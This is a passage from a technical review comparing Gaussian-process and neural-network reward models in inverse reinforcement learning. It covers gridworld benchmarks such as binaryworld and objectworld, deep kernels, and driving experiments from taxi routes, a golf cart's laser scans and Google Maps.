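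GPIRL struggled in binaryworld, which has only nine features, because the reward there changes at almost every step. It coped with 24 features in objectworld, where the reward has a few large regions and depends on only two distances.

Bengio and LeCun use the example of the parity function, which is +1 if an even number of inputs are on and −1 if an odd number are. Binaryworld's reward is closely related to parity. Because four is even and five is odd, the two agree on all 252 patterns where the reward isn't 0. The nine-cell interaction in the variance table is exactly the parity function.

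They cite a theorem that a sum of Gaussian bumps, all of the same width and centred on possible input patterns, needs at least 2^(d−1) bumps to get parity right for d inputs. For nine inputs, that is 256 bumps. GPIRL's learned reward is such a sum when its feature weights are equal, with one bump per inducing point.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to binaryworld, because 260 of the patterns are worth 0 instead of ±1. But solving for the size of each bump gives an even less favourable result. An exact copy of the binaryworld reward needs a bump on all 512 patterns, whatever the bumps' width. An approximate copy could use fewer bumps, and an agent can often behave well with an approximate reward.

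Bengio and LeCun mention that their bound doesn't apply if the centres don't have to be input patterns. In that case, d + 1 bumps are enough for parity, or ten for nine inputs. GPIRL can't place its centres this way because it takes its inducing points from the states of the grid and keeps them fixed.

They also describe the trade-off between wide and narrow kernels that GPIRL faced at objectworld's sharp edges. They report that a kernel classifier trained on parity can fit its training points perfectly but learn something like the opposite of parity on new points. This is the same kind of error as the prediction of −0.83 for a pattern worth +1, though it happens only for training sets of a certain size.

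### Four units are enough for a network

A neural network can avoid the problem by adding up the blue cells first. The network in the final DeepIRL paper uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output relu(z) = max(0, z). If n is the number of blue cells, four such units in a single hidden layer reproduce the reward exactly:

r = relu(n − 3) − 3·relu(n − 4) + 3·relu(n − 5) − relu(n − 6)

For example:

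| n | relu(n − 3) | −3·relu(n − 4) | +3·relu(n − 5) | −relu(n − 6) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | −6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | −9 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

Each unit gives all nine inputs a weight of 1, so it responds only to the count, regardless of arrangement. The network has 45 parameters, including biases, compared with 512 entries in a lookup table. Four units, each with 25 inputs, would still be enough for a 5 × 5 neighbourhood with the same reward rule.

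Bengio and LeCun describe a similar construction for parity. Its first layer has one unit per input, and unit i switches on when at least i inputs are on. Binaryworld needs only three such units, which switch on when at least four, five and six cells are blue, respectively. Their output weights are +1, −2 and +1.

The network generalises differently from the kernel. It gives the same output for any two patterns with four blue cells, even if they have no blue cell in common. But one extra blue cell can change the output from +1 to −1 if it takes the count past a threshold. The reward only has to be a simple function of something the network can calculate from the nine colours, and doesn't have to be smooth in the colours themselves.

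### What a network can represent and what training finds

The four-unit formula shows only that a suitable network exists. A Gaussian process with all 512 inducing points can also represent the binaryworld reward, so the difference in results depends on which reward each method learns from limited demonstrations.

DeepIRL's training does not force the nine input weights to be equal. It could stop at a poor local optimum, or the network could memorise the patterns it has seen. Bengio and LeCun acknowledge that networks with several layers are difficult to train, and that they lack the convex optimisation that makes many kernel methods dependable.

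The evidence that training worked is therefore experimental. DeepIRL produced an accurate map from 128 demonstrations, so it found a good reward at least in that case. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested their convolutional network on binaryworld, giving it only the colour of each cell instead of the nine-colour pattern. Its 3 × 3 filters are the right size to count blue cells, but two layers of them cover a 5 × 5 area, so the network had to learn to ignore the outer 16 cells. As on objectworld, it needed more demonstrations to approach the performance of the network with ready-made features.

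A good reward map doesn't prove that either network learned to count. Nor does success on the transfer test, because a new random grid contains mostly familiar patterns. If a 32 × 32 training grid contains about 443 of the 512 patterns, about 86% of the cells on a new grid have a pattern from the training grid. A stricter test would leave some patterns out of the training grid and check the predicted rewards for only those. A network that had learned to count would get them right, unlike one that had memorised the other patterns.

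### A kernel on the count

There is an obvious objection to using binaryworld as evidence against Gaussian processes. One could simply replace the nine colours with the number of blue cells:

k(n, n′) = β exp(−½ λ (n − n′)²)

The same Gaussian kernel is applied here to a better input, the number of blue cells. All 126 patterns with four blue cells have a correlation of 1 with each other, so evidence about any of them applies to all. The model has only ten values to learn, one for each count from 0 to 9. If λ is 4.6, neighbouring counts have a correlation of only 0.1, so the reward can easily jump from +1 to −1. Counts of 0, 1, 8 and 9 are rare, together accounting for about 4% of cells, but their reward is 0, which the model predicts even without data.

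The objection is correct, and Levine and colleagues had already pointed out that their ordinary kernel favours smooth rewards and that GPIRL can use other kernels. Binaryworld is therefore evidence against kernels that compare patterns cell by cell and assume that similar patterns have similar rewards. It doesn't show that a Gaussian process can't learn this reward.

Whoever chooses the count kernel has already solved most of the problem. Knowing that only the count matters reduces 512 unknown rewards to ten, and that knowledge does not come from the demonstrations. The other methods would also do well with it. A linear model would need just two features, "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", with weights of +1 and −1. BNP-FIRL could describe the reward with two rules if its atomic features were "at least four blue", "at least five blue" and "at least six blue".

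Bengio and LeCun make the same reply in more general terms. A kernel built for one task can contain the right abstractions, but people have to design it, and it may be useless for the next task. They prefer broader assumptions, such as assuming that the function combines simpler functions. Parity varies as much as any function of its inputs can, but a very short program can compute it, so a method that favours short programs could learn it from few examples.

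GPIRL already relied on people to supply the right distances in objectworld. When a roboticist knows which distances or counts are likely to matter, as is often the case, a well-chosen kernel is a sensible way to use that knowledge. DeepIRL's advantage on binaryworld is that it learned a good reward from the same nine colours GPIRL received, without anyone telling it to count them.

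## Could a better Gaussian process have kept up?

Five months after DeepIRL appeared, Jin and colleagues published DGP-IRL, which used a Gaussian process that learned its own features. It did well on binaryworld and beat GPIRL on both gridworlds, but they didn't compare it with a neural network. Statisticians also had ways to reduce a Gaussian process's computation and avoid a fixed kernel, though IRL researchers seem to have rarely used them for rewards.

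### Two Gaussian processes in a row

GPIRL goes straight from a state's features to its reward. DGP-IRL adds a step in between:

1. A first Gaussian process turns the features of each state into m learned coordinates.
2. The model adds some random noise to these coordinates.
3. A second Gaussian process turns the noisy coordinates into a reward.
4. The soft Bellman recursion turns the rewards into action probabilities, as in GPIRL.

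Training fits both layers together, so the demonstrations influence the coordinates as well as the reward.

Binaryworld shows why this can help. Suppose one learned coordinate is the number of blue cells. Changing a cell's colour always changes this count by 1, so the count is a smooth function that GPIRL's kernel can learn easily. The second layer then has to learn the reward from the count, which is as easy as it would be if someone had supplied the count by hand.

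*The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) explains the general principle that the first layer can stretch the inputs so that a sharp jump becomes a smooth change for the second layer. GPIRL's warped kernel also stretches its inputs, but it treats each feature separately, so it can't add up nine cells.

Each layer has K inducing points. The first layer's points are a subset of the states' feature lists, while the second layer's points lie in the learned space and can move during training. Computation scales as O(nK²) for n states, as in GPIRL, and DGP-IRL still has to solve the MDP at every step.

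### The variational bound

As in GPIRL, the exact objective is an average that has no formula, this time over all possible coordinates as well as rewards. Jin and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on its logarithm. To get one they can calculate, they simplify the unknowns:

| Quantity | What the method keeps |
|---|---|
| Coordinates at the first layer's inducing points | A normal distribution, with a mean and a covariance |
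| Noise-free coordinates of every state | The distribution that follows from the row above |
| Noisy coordinates of every state | One value each |
| Rewards at the second layer's inducing points | One value each |
| Reward of every state | One value, calculated from the two rows above |

The bound is then:

L_M + L_G − L_KL + L_B − (nm/2) log(2π/λ)

Here λ is the precision of the noise, which is 1 divided by its variance.

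- **L_M** is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, given the single reward value for each state.
- **L_G** is the log-probability of the second layer's inducing rewards under its Gaussian-process prior. GPIRL has the same term.
- **L_KL** measures how far the distribution at the first layer's inducing points has moved from its prior. With one point and a prior variance of 1, moving the mean from 0 to 2 costs 2 units.
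- **L_B** is −λ/2 times the total variance of the noise-free coordinates, so it penalises uncertainty about them.
- The last term gets worse as λ falls, so an optimiser can't escape the variance penalty by setting λ close to 0.

L_KL and L_B push the variance in opposite directions. For a single state located at a single inducing point, with a prior variance of 1, L_KL alone would keep the variance at 1 and L_B alone would reduce it to 0. If λ is 9, the two terms balance at a variance of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

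The demonstrations don't directly affect this balance. L_M depends on the means of the coordinates but not on their covariance, so for given kernels and λ, the best covariance is the same whatever the expert did. The best means are also those MAP estimation would find. The distribution that Jin and colleagues keep therefore doesn't show how firmly the demonstrations determine the reward, although they credit their Bayesian training with "principled uncertainty handling".

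For new environments, the DGP-IRL paper describes a full average over the remaining uncertainty but uses point estimates in practice because the average takes too much computation. DGP-IRL therefore improved GPIRL's features without fixing its uncertainty estimates.

### What DGP-IRL achieved on the gridworlds

On objectworld, Jin and colleagues compared DGP-IRL with GPIRL and three linear methods, including linear MaxEnt. With 64 demonstrations and continuous features, the linear methods missed the structure of the reward. GPIRL's reward map was more accurate but noisy, and DGP-IRL's was the closest to the truth. DGP-IRL also had the lowest EVD on both training and transfer grids, with a clearer lead when there were more demonstrations. (It also did best on their highway simulator.)

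Given 128 demonstrations on binaryworld, DGP-IRL recovered the reward map more accurately than GPIRL and three linear methods. Jin and colleagues also plotted the states in two dimensions of the original feature space, where states with different rewards were mixed together. When they plotted the states in two dimensions of the learned feature space, states with the same reward formed clear clusters.

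The clusters show that the first layer was useful, but they are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look. The second layer gives similar rewards to nearby points, so a model that fits the rewards must move states with different rewards apart, even if it has only memorised them. The transfer test is better evidence, and DGP-IRL did significantly better than GPIRL on it.

Jin and colleagues call GPIRL's training performance satisfactory, while Wulfmeier and colleagues say it "struggles". Both groups found that it generalised poorly. Neither tabulated GPIRL's scores, so they might be describing fairly similar curves.

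A model that mostly memorises would also do better on the training grid than on a new one. If the expert visits 256 cells of a 32 × 32 training grid, about 54% of that grid's cells, including the visited ones, have a familiar pattern, compared with 39% on a new grid.

A more important gap in the evidence is that Jin and colleagues' reported baselines don't include a neural network, even though they cite the DeepIRL paper and borrow binaryworld from it. They argue that most deep models need massive amounts of data and can be impractical for IRL, whereas deep Gaussian processes can learn from less. That is plausible, but they didn't test it against DeepIRL, which had also produced an accurate binaryworld map from 128 demonstrations.

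### A network and a Gaussian process in the same method

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (Li and Burdick, 2017) compared neural networks and Gaussian processes directly, although its Gaussian process had only one layer. The method uses either model to learn a function f(s) = r(s) + γV(s) and then calculates the reward by subtraction, which avoids planning during training.

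On an objectworld with 7,225 states, one training step took:

| Method | Solves the MDP at each step | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MaxEnt | Yes | 12,234 |
| DeepIRL | Yes | 230 |
| Their method with a Gaussian process | No | 9.3 |
| Their method with a network | No | 2.2 |

The Gaussian process without planning was about 25 times faster than the network with planning. Replacing that Gaussian process with a network made it only four times faster again. Li and Burdick warn that the implementations affect the times, and the effect must be large, since a linear model should not be 53 times slower than DeepIRL. The last two rows are easier to compare because both versions used the same software.

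The researchers tested accuracy on a 5 × 5 grid, which is too small to show much about generalisation. The network started to overfit after a certain number of training steps. The Gaussian process depended on its inducing points, and the researchers had no general rule for choosing them. They gave this dependence as one reason for using only the network on their real application, a problem with 80,000 states based on the movements of patients with spinal cord injuries.

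### Training on small batches

*Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence, 2013) had already shown how to train Gaussian processes on millions of examples. Its stochastic variational method keeps a normal distribution over the values at m inducing points and writes the training objective as a sum with one term per example, so each step can use a small random batch. The computation per step grows as m³ and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

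For example, they predicted the log prices of apartments from 75,000 sales, using 800 inducing points and batches of 1,000. The mean squared error was 0.43, compared with about 0.50 for ordinary Gaussian processes trained on up to 1,200 sales.

Small batches work for sale prices because each price depends on the function at only one location. In GPIRL, the probability of a recorded action depends on the rewards of all the states the agent might reach afterwards, so even a batch of ten actions needs all those rewards and a full planning run. DeepIRL has the same problem, so small batches wouldn't have given it an advantage either.

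A more useful idea for IRL is to fix the number of inducing points, instead of adding one for every visited state as GPIRL does. *Input Dependent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2021) explains that inducing points don't have to come from the data and that their positions can be learned during training. Some problems need several hundred, which still takes little compute.

So the growth in computing time that Wulfmeier and colleagues criticised was partly avoidable. Their other objection, that complicated rewards need more inducing points, still holds as long as the kernel compares raw features. Faster training wouldn't have helped much on binaryworld, where computing time wasn't the problem.

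Training in batches becomes practical if the model represents values instead of rewards. In Li and Burdick's method, for example, the probability of an action depends only on the values of the possible next states. They didn't use stochastic variational training, but their likelihood would have allowed it.

### Deep kernels

A deep kernel passes the features through a neural network g and applies an ordinary kernel to the outputs:

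k(x, x′) = k₀(g(x), g(x′))

On binaryworld, g could learn to count the blue cells, like the first layer of DGP-IRL. Wilson, Hu and Salakhutdinov (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, write that the approach is appealing because it combines a network's learned features with a Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates. One can train the network first and freeze it, or train it together with the Gaussian process.

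Training the neural network and the Gaussian process together is risky with little data. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) shows that a deep kernel can overfit even more than an ordinary network. According to *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024), the usual Gaussian-process objective encourages the network to correlate all the data points, including barely related ones.

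In the two-point example from GPIRL, if both rewards are 1, the GP log-likelihood rises from 0.30 at a correlation of 0.9 to 2.6 at 0.999. A flexible network can bring almost any two states that close together. If the demonstrations provide little information about a pattern with five blue cells, the network could place it next to one with four and give both a reward of +1.

The complexity term in the objective doesn't reliably prevent overfitting. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) points out that a deep kernel can overfit while appearing to have low complexity. Small batches reduce the problem, but they are hard to use in IRL when the model represents the reward. A fully Bayesian treatment of the network also helps, but requires more computation. A deep kernel might therefore have matched DeepIRL on binaryworld but lost GPIRL's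 advantage when there are few demonstrations.

Nobody seems to have tested a deep kernel, which applies a kernel to a network's learned features, as the reward model on objectworld or binaryworld. The closest published IRL method is QVIRL, which uses a deep kernel to model Q-values instead of rewards (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### Very wide networks are Gaussian processes

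Neural networks and Gaussian processes are less different than the IRL comparisons suggest. A network with random weights is a random function, which becomes a Gaussian process as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) explains that each unit then sums a very large number of random contributions, so its value follows a normal distribution.

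The kernel of this Gaussian process is an average over the hidden units. In a narrow network, the average depends on the particular weights, so learning can change it. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives that the variance of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/width, so only one kernel is left in the limit of infinite width. Bayesian learning can't change that kernel, however much data there is.

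Similarly, a very wide network trained by gradient descent learns like a kernel method under one common way of scaling the weights. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the architecture then fixes the features, regardless of the data. Other scalings avoid this limit.

Such a network would have much the same trouble with binaryworld as GPIRL. Suppose it has one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases, and the inputs are −1 for red and +1 for blue. The correlation in the infinite-width limit depends only on how many cells differ:

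| Cells that differ | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.03 |

A pattern with four blue cells would have a correlation of 0.81 with neighbours that have the opposite reward, but only 0.03 with another four-blue pattern that differs from it in eight cells. DeepIRL avoided this problem because its network was narrow enough and trained freely enough for its features to change.

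Pleiss and Cunningham prove that deep Gaussian processes have the same weakness, because they become ordinary Gaussian processes when their hidden layers are infinitely wide. In their experiments, deep Gaussian processes often did best with one or two learned coordinates per layer. On small datasets, networks with weight decay did best with at most 16 hidden units. The first DeepIRL network had three hidden units per layer.

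The practical advantage on binaryworld therefore comes from learning features, which both DeepIRL and DGP-IRL do. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that this advantage can be very large. The proof uses rules that are satisfied when every condition in at least one of m groups holds. A two-layer network can learn these rules with gradient-based training in time that grows roughly like exp(m^⅔), whatever the input distribution. A linear model with fixed features needs a feature set whose size grows exponentially in m.

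The theorem is about classification, and learned features don't always perform better. Barzilai notes that researchers strongly believe ordinary network training can't learn parity functions efficiently when there are many inputs. Binaryworld's reward is closely related to parity, so DeepIRL's success with nine cells doesn't guarantee success on a much larger version of the task.

### Why few researchers used DGP-IRL

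Later papers usually chose GPIRL or DeepIRL as their baseline. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) compared its method with DeepIRL on objectworld, and *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019) used GPIRL. In 2020, *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* named three standout nonlinear methods, none of them DGP-IRL. Bui and colleagues cited DGP-IRL as state of the art in 2022 but ran only GPIRL.

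None of these papers explains why it left DGP-IRL out. Convenience is one likely reason. GPIRL came in a toolbox that already included the benchmarks, while Jin and colleagues supplied their DGP-IRL code as supplementary material. DGP-IRL also needed a specially derived bound, whereas DeepIRL could learn features with standard neural-network software.

The benefits may also have been too small to justify the effort. DGP-IRL still required planning at every step and gave no uncertainty estimates for its predictions. Bui and colleagues left Gaussian processes out of their taxi experiment partly because using them would have required solving a separate MDP for each destination. That requirement isn't specific to Gaussian processes, and adding a second layer would not have removed it.

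Researchers did make some use of deep Gaussian processes and wide-network kernels in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning using deep Gaussian processes* (2020) used them to predict how an environment changes after each action. In *Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Dual Kernels* (2020), Goumiri, Priest and Schneider tried wide-network kernels on a standard task in which a car has to get up a hill. These kernels did at least as well as the usual Gaussian kernel, but the reward was given as part of the task and did not have to be learned.

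## What do the driving experiments compare?

Gaussian-process rewards did well in a highway simulator, where researchers compared them mainly with linear rewards. Neural-network rewards did well on real vehicles and road maps, where researchers compared them with hand-made cost maps, linear rewards or simple driving rules. None of these experiments tested both kinds of model on the same driving data. The experiments are good evidence of what each kind can do, but researchers adopted networks without directly testing whether they were better.

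### The simulated highway

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a three-lane highway as well as on objectworld. The other vehicles all move at the same constant speed, and the agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. Each other vehicle is a car or a motorcycle, and is either civilian or police. The features are the agent's speed and lane, and its distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind, ahead and behind.

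The driver wants to go as fast as possible, but not more than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. As in objectworld, a linear reward can't express this, because the penalty applies only when the driver is both that fast and that close to the police.

Each method received between 2 and 64 simulated demonstrations of 32 steps each. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than linear MaxEnt and FIRL on the training highways but much better on new ones. A reward can fit one highway for the wrong reasons. For example, if most police vehicles on the training highway happen to be in the left lane, a penalty for using that lane would produce sensible driving there but fail on the next highway. With continuous features, linear rewards had trouble even on the training highways.

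Levine and colleagues also used 2 to 16 human demonstrations. GPIRL again learned a more accurate reward than the other methods and scored about as well as it had with simulated demonstrations. This suggests that the MaxEnt model reasonably describes human mistakes. However, the human drivers were acting out the same police rule. This provided the known true reward needed to calculate EVD, but it means the test covered human errors and not human preferences.

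Choi and Kim ran a similar simulation in 2013 with 31 yes/no features, including "the nearest police car is at most 2 away". BNP-FIRL did slightly worse than GPIRL and better than FIRL. Both BNP-FIRL and GPIRL learned rewards that looked very similar to the true one. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy, so the simulation didn't test the advantage that BNP-FIRL had on objectworld when the expert made random mistakes.

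Jin and colleagues used a shorter highway and a top speed three times that of the traffic. DGP-IRL, their layered Gaussian process, had a lower EVD than GPIRL on the training highways and the lowest probability of speeding near the police. They report no scores for new highways, where GPIRL had previously shown its largest lead over other methods, so it isn't clear whether the second layer helped the reward generalise.

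None of these three comparisons included a neural network, and the DeepIRL paper used only objectworld and binaryworld. A network would probably learn the police rule well, as DeepIRL did with the objectworld rule, but the highway experiments didn't test this.

### Taxi routes in San Francisco

Choi and Kim also used real data, in the earliest real-world driving test of a nonparametric reward among the methods compared here. They selected 500 trips by 10 taxis, covering 1,137 miles, and matched the GPS traces to a map of San Francisco with 20,531 road segments. The task was to predict the driver's route from its start and destination.

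Each road segment is a state, and each turn is an action. The reward is negative everywhere except at the destination, so a model learns which roads and turns drivers dislike least. The 18 yes/no features describe the road's type, speed limit and number of lanes, whether it is one-way, and the angle of the turn.

| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Route distance predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
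| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set by a simple counting rule | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Linear reward, MaxEnt expert | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Linear reward, action-based expert | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| BNP-FIRL | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The route scores are much lower because one early mistake can put the predicted route on different roads from the driver's for the rest of the trip.

Choi and Kim left GPIRL out of the comparison because each trip has its own destination and therefore its own MDP, and they did not find it straightforward to make GPIRL share one reward among many MDPs. This is more a software problem than a limit of Gaussian processes. In principle, one could calculate each trip's log-likelihood separately, add them up and adjust the same inducing rewards.

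On this data, the choice of expert model seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward model. The two linear methods in the table used the same features but different expert models, and their scores differed by 4.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The last two methods used the same expert model, and BNP-FIRL's learned combinations of features improved the scores by only 1.3 and 1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain is not very large compared with the standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7.

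BNP-FIRL's rules were easy to check. The largest penalty, −2.40, was for hard left turns. Highways had a larger penalty (−0.27) than primary streets (−0.11), which makes sense for trips that averaged 2.27 miles.

### Laser scans from Milton Keynes

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) took DeepIRL from gridworlds to a real vehicle. Over the course of a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart for more than 120 km on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. The researchers cut the recordings into more than 25,000 paths of about 15 m each.

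Two laser scanners on the cart measured its surroundings. The researchers projected the laser points onto a 25 × 25 m grid of 10,000 cells, each 0.25 m wide. For each cell, the network receives the mean height of the points, the variance of their heights, and whether any scan reached the cell. It outputs a cost (a negative reward) for each cell, and a planner can then search for a low-cost path.

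They tried three convolutional networks:

- The standard network is a plain sequence of convolutional layers.
- The pooling network keeps only the strongest response in each small area. It can recognise an obstacle without knowing exactly where it is, but it loses some information about position.
- The multi-scale network has one branch with pooling and one without, and combines their outputs.

The baseline was a hand-made cost map that the team already used on its vehicles. It marks areas with a large variance in height as obstacles and enlarges each obstacle to allow for the size of the cart. Areas without laser data count as impassable when the map is used to check whether a path is drivable.

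| | Standard network | Pooling network | Multi-scale network | Hand-made map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 69.35 | 69.73 | 65.39 | 78.13 |
| Path distance | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.284 |
| False negatives | 0.471 | 1.000 | 0.206 | 0.441 |
| False positives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower values are better in every row. The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the drivers' paths are under each map. It is 12.74 lower for the multi-scale network than for the hand-made map, which makes each step about 24% more probable. Over the roughly 60 steps of a 15 m path, that compounds to make an average path about 340,000 times as probable. The path distance measures how far the drivers' paths are from paths sampled from the model.

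The networks predictably score higher on likelihood because they were trained to make human paths probable and the hand-made map was not. The error rates are more informative for a vehicle that has to plan. A false negative is a drivable path that a map rejects, and a false positive is a colliding path that it accepts. The experiment included no real crashes, so the researchers drew artificial collision paths. They set each network's cost threshold to reject all of these paths. The networks' false-positive rates of zero therefore result from the threshold and are not independent evidence of safety.

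At that setting, the multi-scale network rejected 21% of drivable paths, compared with 44% for the hand-made map. The standard network did slightly worse than the hand-made map, and the pooling network rejected every path. Whether a neural network beat the hand-made map therefore depended on its architecture.

The test was also easier for the networks than it looks. *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* (Wulfmeier, 2018) reports that neighbouring paths overlapped by 50–60%. The researchers assigned 5% of the paths to the test set at random, so most test paths probably shared ground with training paths. Using a different town for the test would have measured generalisation better.

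### A scanner tilted by one degree

In another experiment, the researchers introduced an error of 1° in the pitch of one laser scanner. At a distance of 10 m, this moves a measured point up or down by about 17 cm. The two scanners then give different heights for flat ground, and the difference grows with distance. The hand-made map registers the extra variance in height as an obstacle.

| With the tilted scanner | Multi-scale network | Hand-made map |
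|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 69.35 | 89.40 |
| Path distance | 0.267 | 0.432 |
| False negatives | 0.525 | 0.971 |

The hand-made map rejected 97% of the drivable paths, which would leave the cart almost unable to move. The network rejected 53%. This was more than the hand-made map rejected when the scanner was correctly aligned, but it would still let the cart get around in many places.

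The network did better because it learned from data that contained the fault. Drivers had repeatedly crossed ground with this pattern of heights, so the network could learn that such ground was safe. This is useful if a fleet has a constant error that nobody has noticed. The result is much weaker evidence about how the network would perform if a scanner were knocked out of position after training.

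### Why GPIRL was not in the comparison

The Milton Keynes study compared neural networks with a hand-made cost map. It did not test linear MaxEnt or any Gaussian-process reward model, including GPIRL. Wulfmeier and colleagues argued that the amount of training data could make GPIRL "completely intractable". Wulfmeier repeated the argument more firmly in 2018, but ran GPIRL only on the gridworlds.

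The argument is correct for GPIRL as Levine and colleagues designed it, with an inducing point for every visited state. If each path crosses 60 cells, 25,000 paths would give 1.5 million inducing points, and inverting the kernel matrix once would take more than ten years at ten billion operations per second. A fixed number of inducing points would have avoided this, so the argument doesn't apply to Gaussian processes in general.

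The raw input is a better reason to expect GPIRL to struggle, because someone would again have to supply spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Wulfmeier and colleagues also note that good features for stairs, ramps and bollards are hard to design. This is a convincing reason to prefer a convolutional network for this task, but we can't infer from it how large the difference in performance would have been. GPIRL with hand-made features and a limited set of inducing points would have been a useful baseline.

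### Blurred costs where nobody drove

All three networks produced blurred costs around obstacles because DeepIRL's error signal is close to 0 in any cell that neither the drivers nor the modelled paths visit. One demonstrated path crosses about 60 of the 10,000 cells, and most drivers stayed near the middle of the footpath, so the networks get plenty of information about open ground but very little about exactly where a wall begins.

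Distance makes the problem worse. Laser points become sparser farther from the cart, so the same bollard looks different at 3 m and at 12 m, and the network rarely gets feedback about how it looks from farther away.

Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, addressed this by training the network in two stages:

1. Train it to reproduce the hand-made cost map. This gives an error signal for every cell, and a program can generate the targets from the laser data without any human labelling.
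2. Continue training with DeepIRL on the human demonstrations, which can correct the hand-made map where it disagrees with the drivers.

They used the Milton Keynes recordings but shorter paths, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| | Hand-made map | Network without pretraining | Network with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 56.40 | 47.54 | 46.77 |
| Path distance | 0.286 | 0.218 | 0.182 |

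Pretraining barely changed the likelihood, but it reduced the path distance by about 17%. It also increased the network's precision, the share of accepted paths that were drivable. The pretrained network was almost as precise as the very cautious hand-made map, and it accepted many more of the drivable paths.

The researchers also looked at individual scenes that the hand-made rules handle badly. The rules mark a cell as an obstacle if the heights in it vary too much. They can wrongly mark a slope that the cart can drive up, or an underpass, because the scanner detects both the floor and the ceiling. They can also miss stairs, which the cart can't use, if the heights vary too little. In the examples shown, the pretrained network distinguished slopes from stairs and drew clearer boundaries around obstacles. These visual examples don't show how often the network would get such scenes right.

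The learned maps still showed false obstacles beyond about 13 m, where the demonstrations ended. The modelled paths went further than the demonstrated ones, so training lowered the reward of the distant cells. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat this as a way to limit how far ahead the vehicle relies on its sensors. That may be acceptable for short-range planning, but a longer-range planner would have to ignore the false obstacles.

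A Gaussian process can do something close to pretraining by using the hand-made cost map as its prior mean. The reward then returns to the hand-made cost wherever the demonstrations provide no evidence. A pretrained network is not guaranteed to do this, because all cells share the same weights and changing them for one cell can affect the others. Wulfmeier reduced the learning rate and stopped training early to keep training on the demonstrations from overriding the pretraining. Another idea under investigation was to learn only the difference between the hand-made cost and the drivers' apparent cost, which would be even closer to the Gaussian-process approach.

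### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran by far the largest of these experiments, described in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Their road network has about 200 million states, each a road segment, and they trained on 110 million routes that people drove while using navigation. As with the San Francisco taxis, they aimed to predict the route from its start and destination.

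The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. To simplify planning, their method, RHIP, uses the MaxEnt model only for the first few road segments after each point on the driver's route, then assumes the driver takes the best route from there. Using MaxEnt for ten segments gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than when using it for the whole route. Training the worldwide model still took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster.

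The main baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of routes that exactly matched the person's route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the paper reports a gain of 24.1%, based on a smaller set of cities.

This looks like a major success for neural-network rewards, but much of the gain came from another part of the model. Barnes and colleagues compared several reward models in nine cities, all trained with RHIP except the baseline:

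| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | Not given | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One parameter per connection | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus one parameter per connection | About 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

On its own, the network improved on the linear reward by less than one percentage point. With the full MaxEnt model, the objective DeepIRL uses, its lead for driving was only 0.2 points. Giving every connection (a permitted move from one road segment to the next) its own parameter added about four points.

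The model with one parameter per connection is essentially a lookup table, with a penalty that favours values of zero. It works here because the environment is the same at test time and there are enough routes to fill in much of the table. It can also correct errors in the map data. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment.

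The network made a bigger difference to the predicted probabilities. The table alone had a negative log-likelihood of 26.7 for driving, compared with 3.9 for the linear reward and 2.9 for the network and table together. The network probably supplies a reasonable reward for connections for which the table has little information. An application that needs the probability of each route would therefore benefit more from the network than one that needs only the best route.

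Barnes and colleagues did not test a Gaussian process. Slow evaluation, a common argument against using one, would not affect users of their system, because it calculates the reward of every connection once, stores the results and answers each request with a fast graph search. Training a Gaussian process on data of this size would still be difficult.

### A self-driving car in Las Vegas

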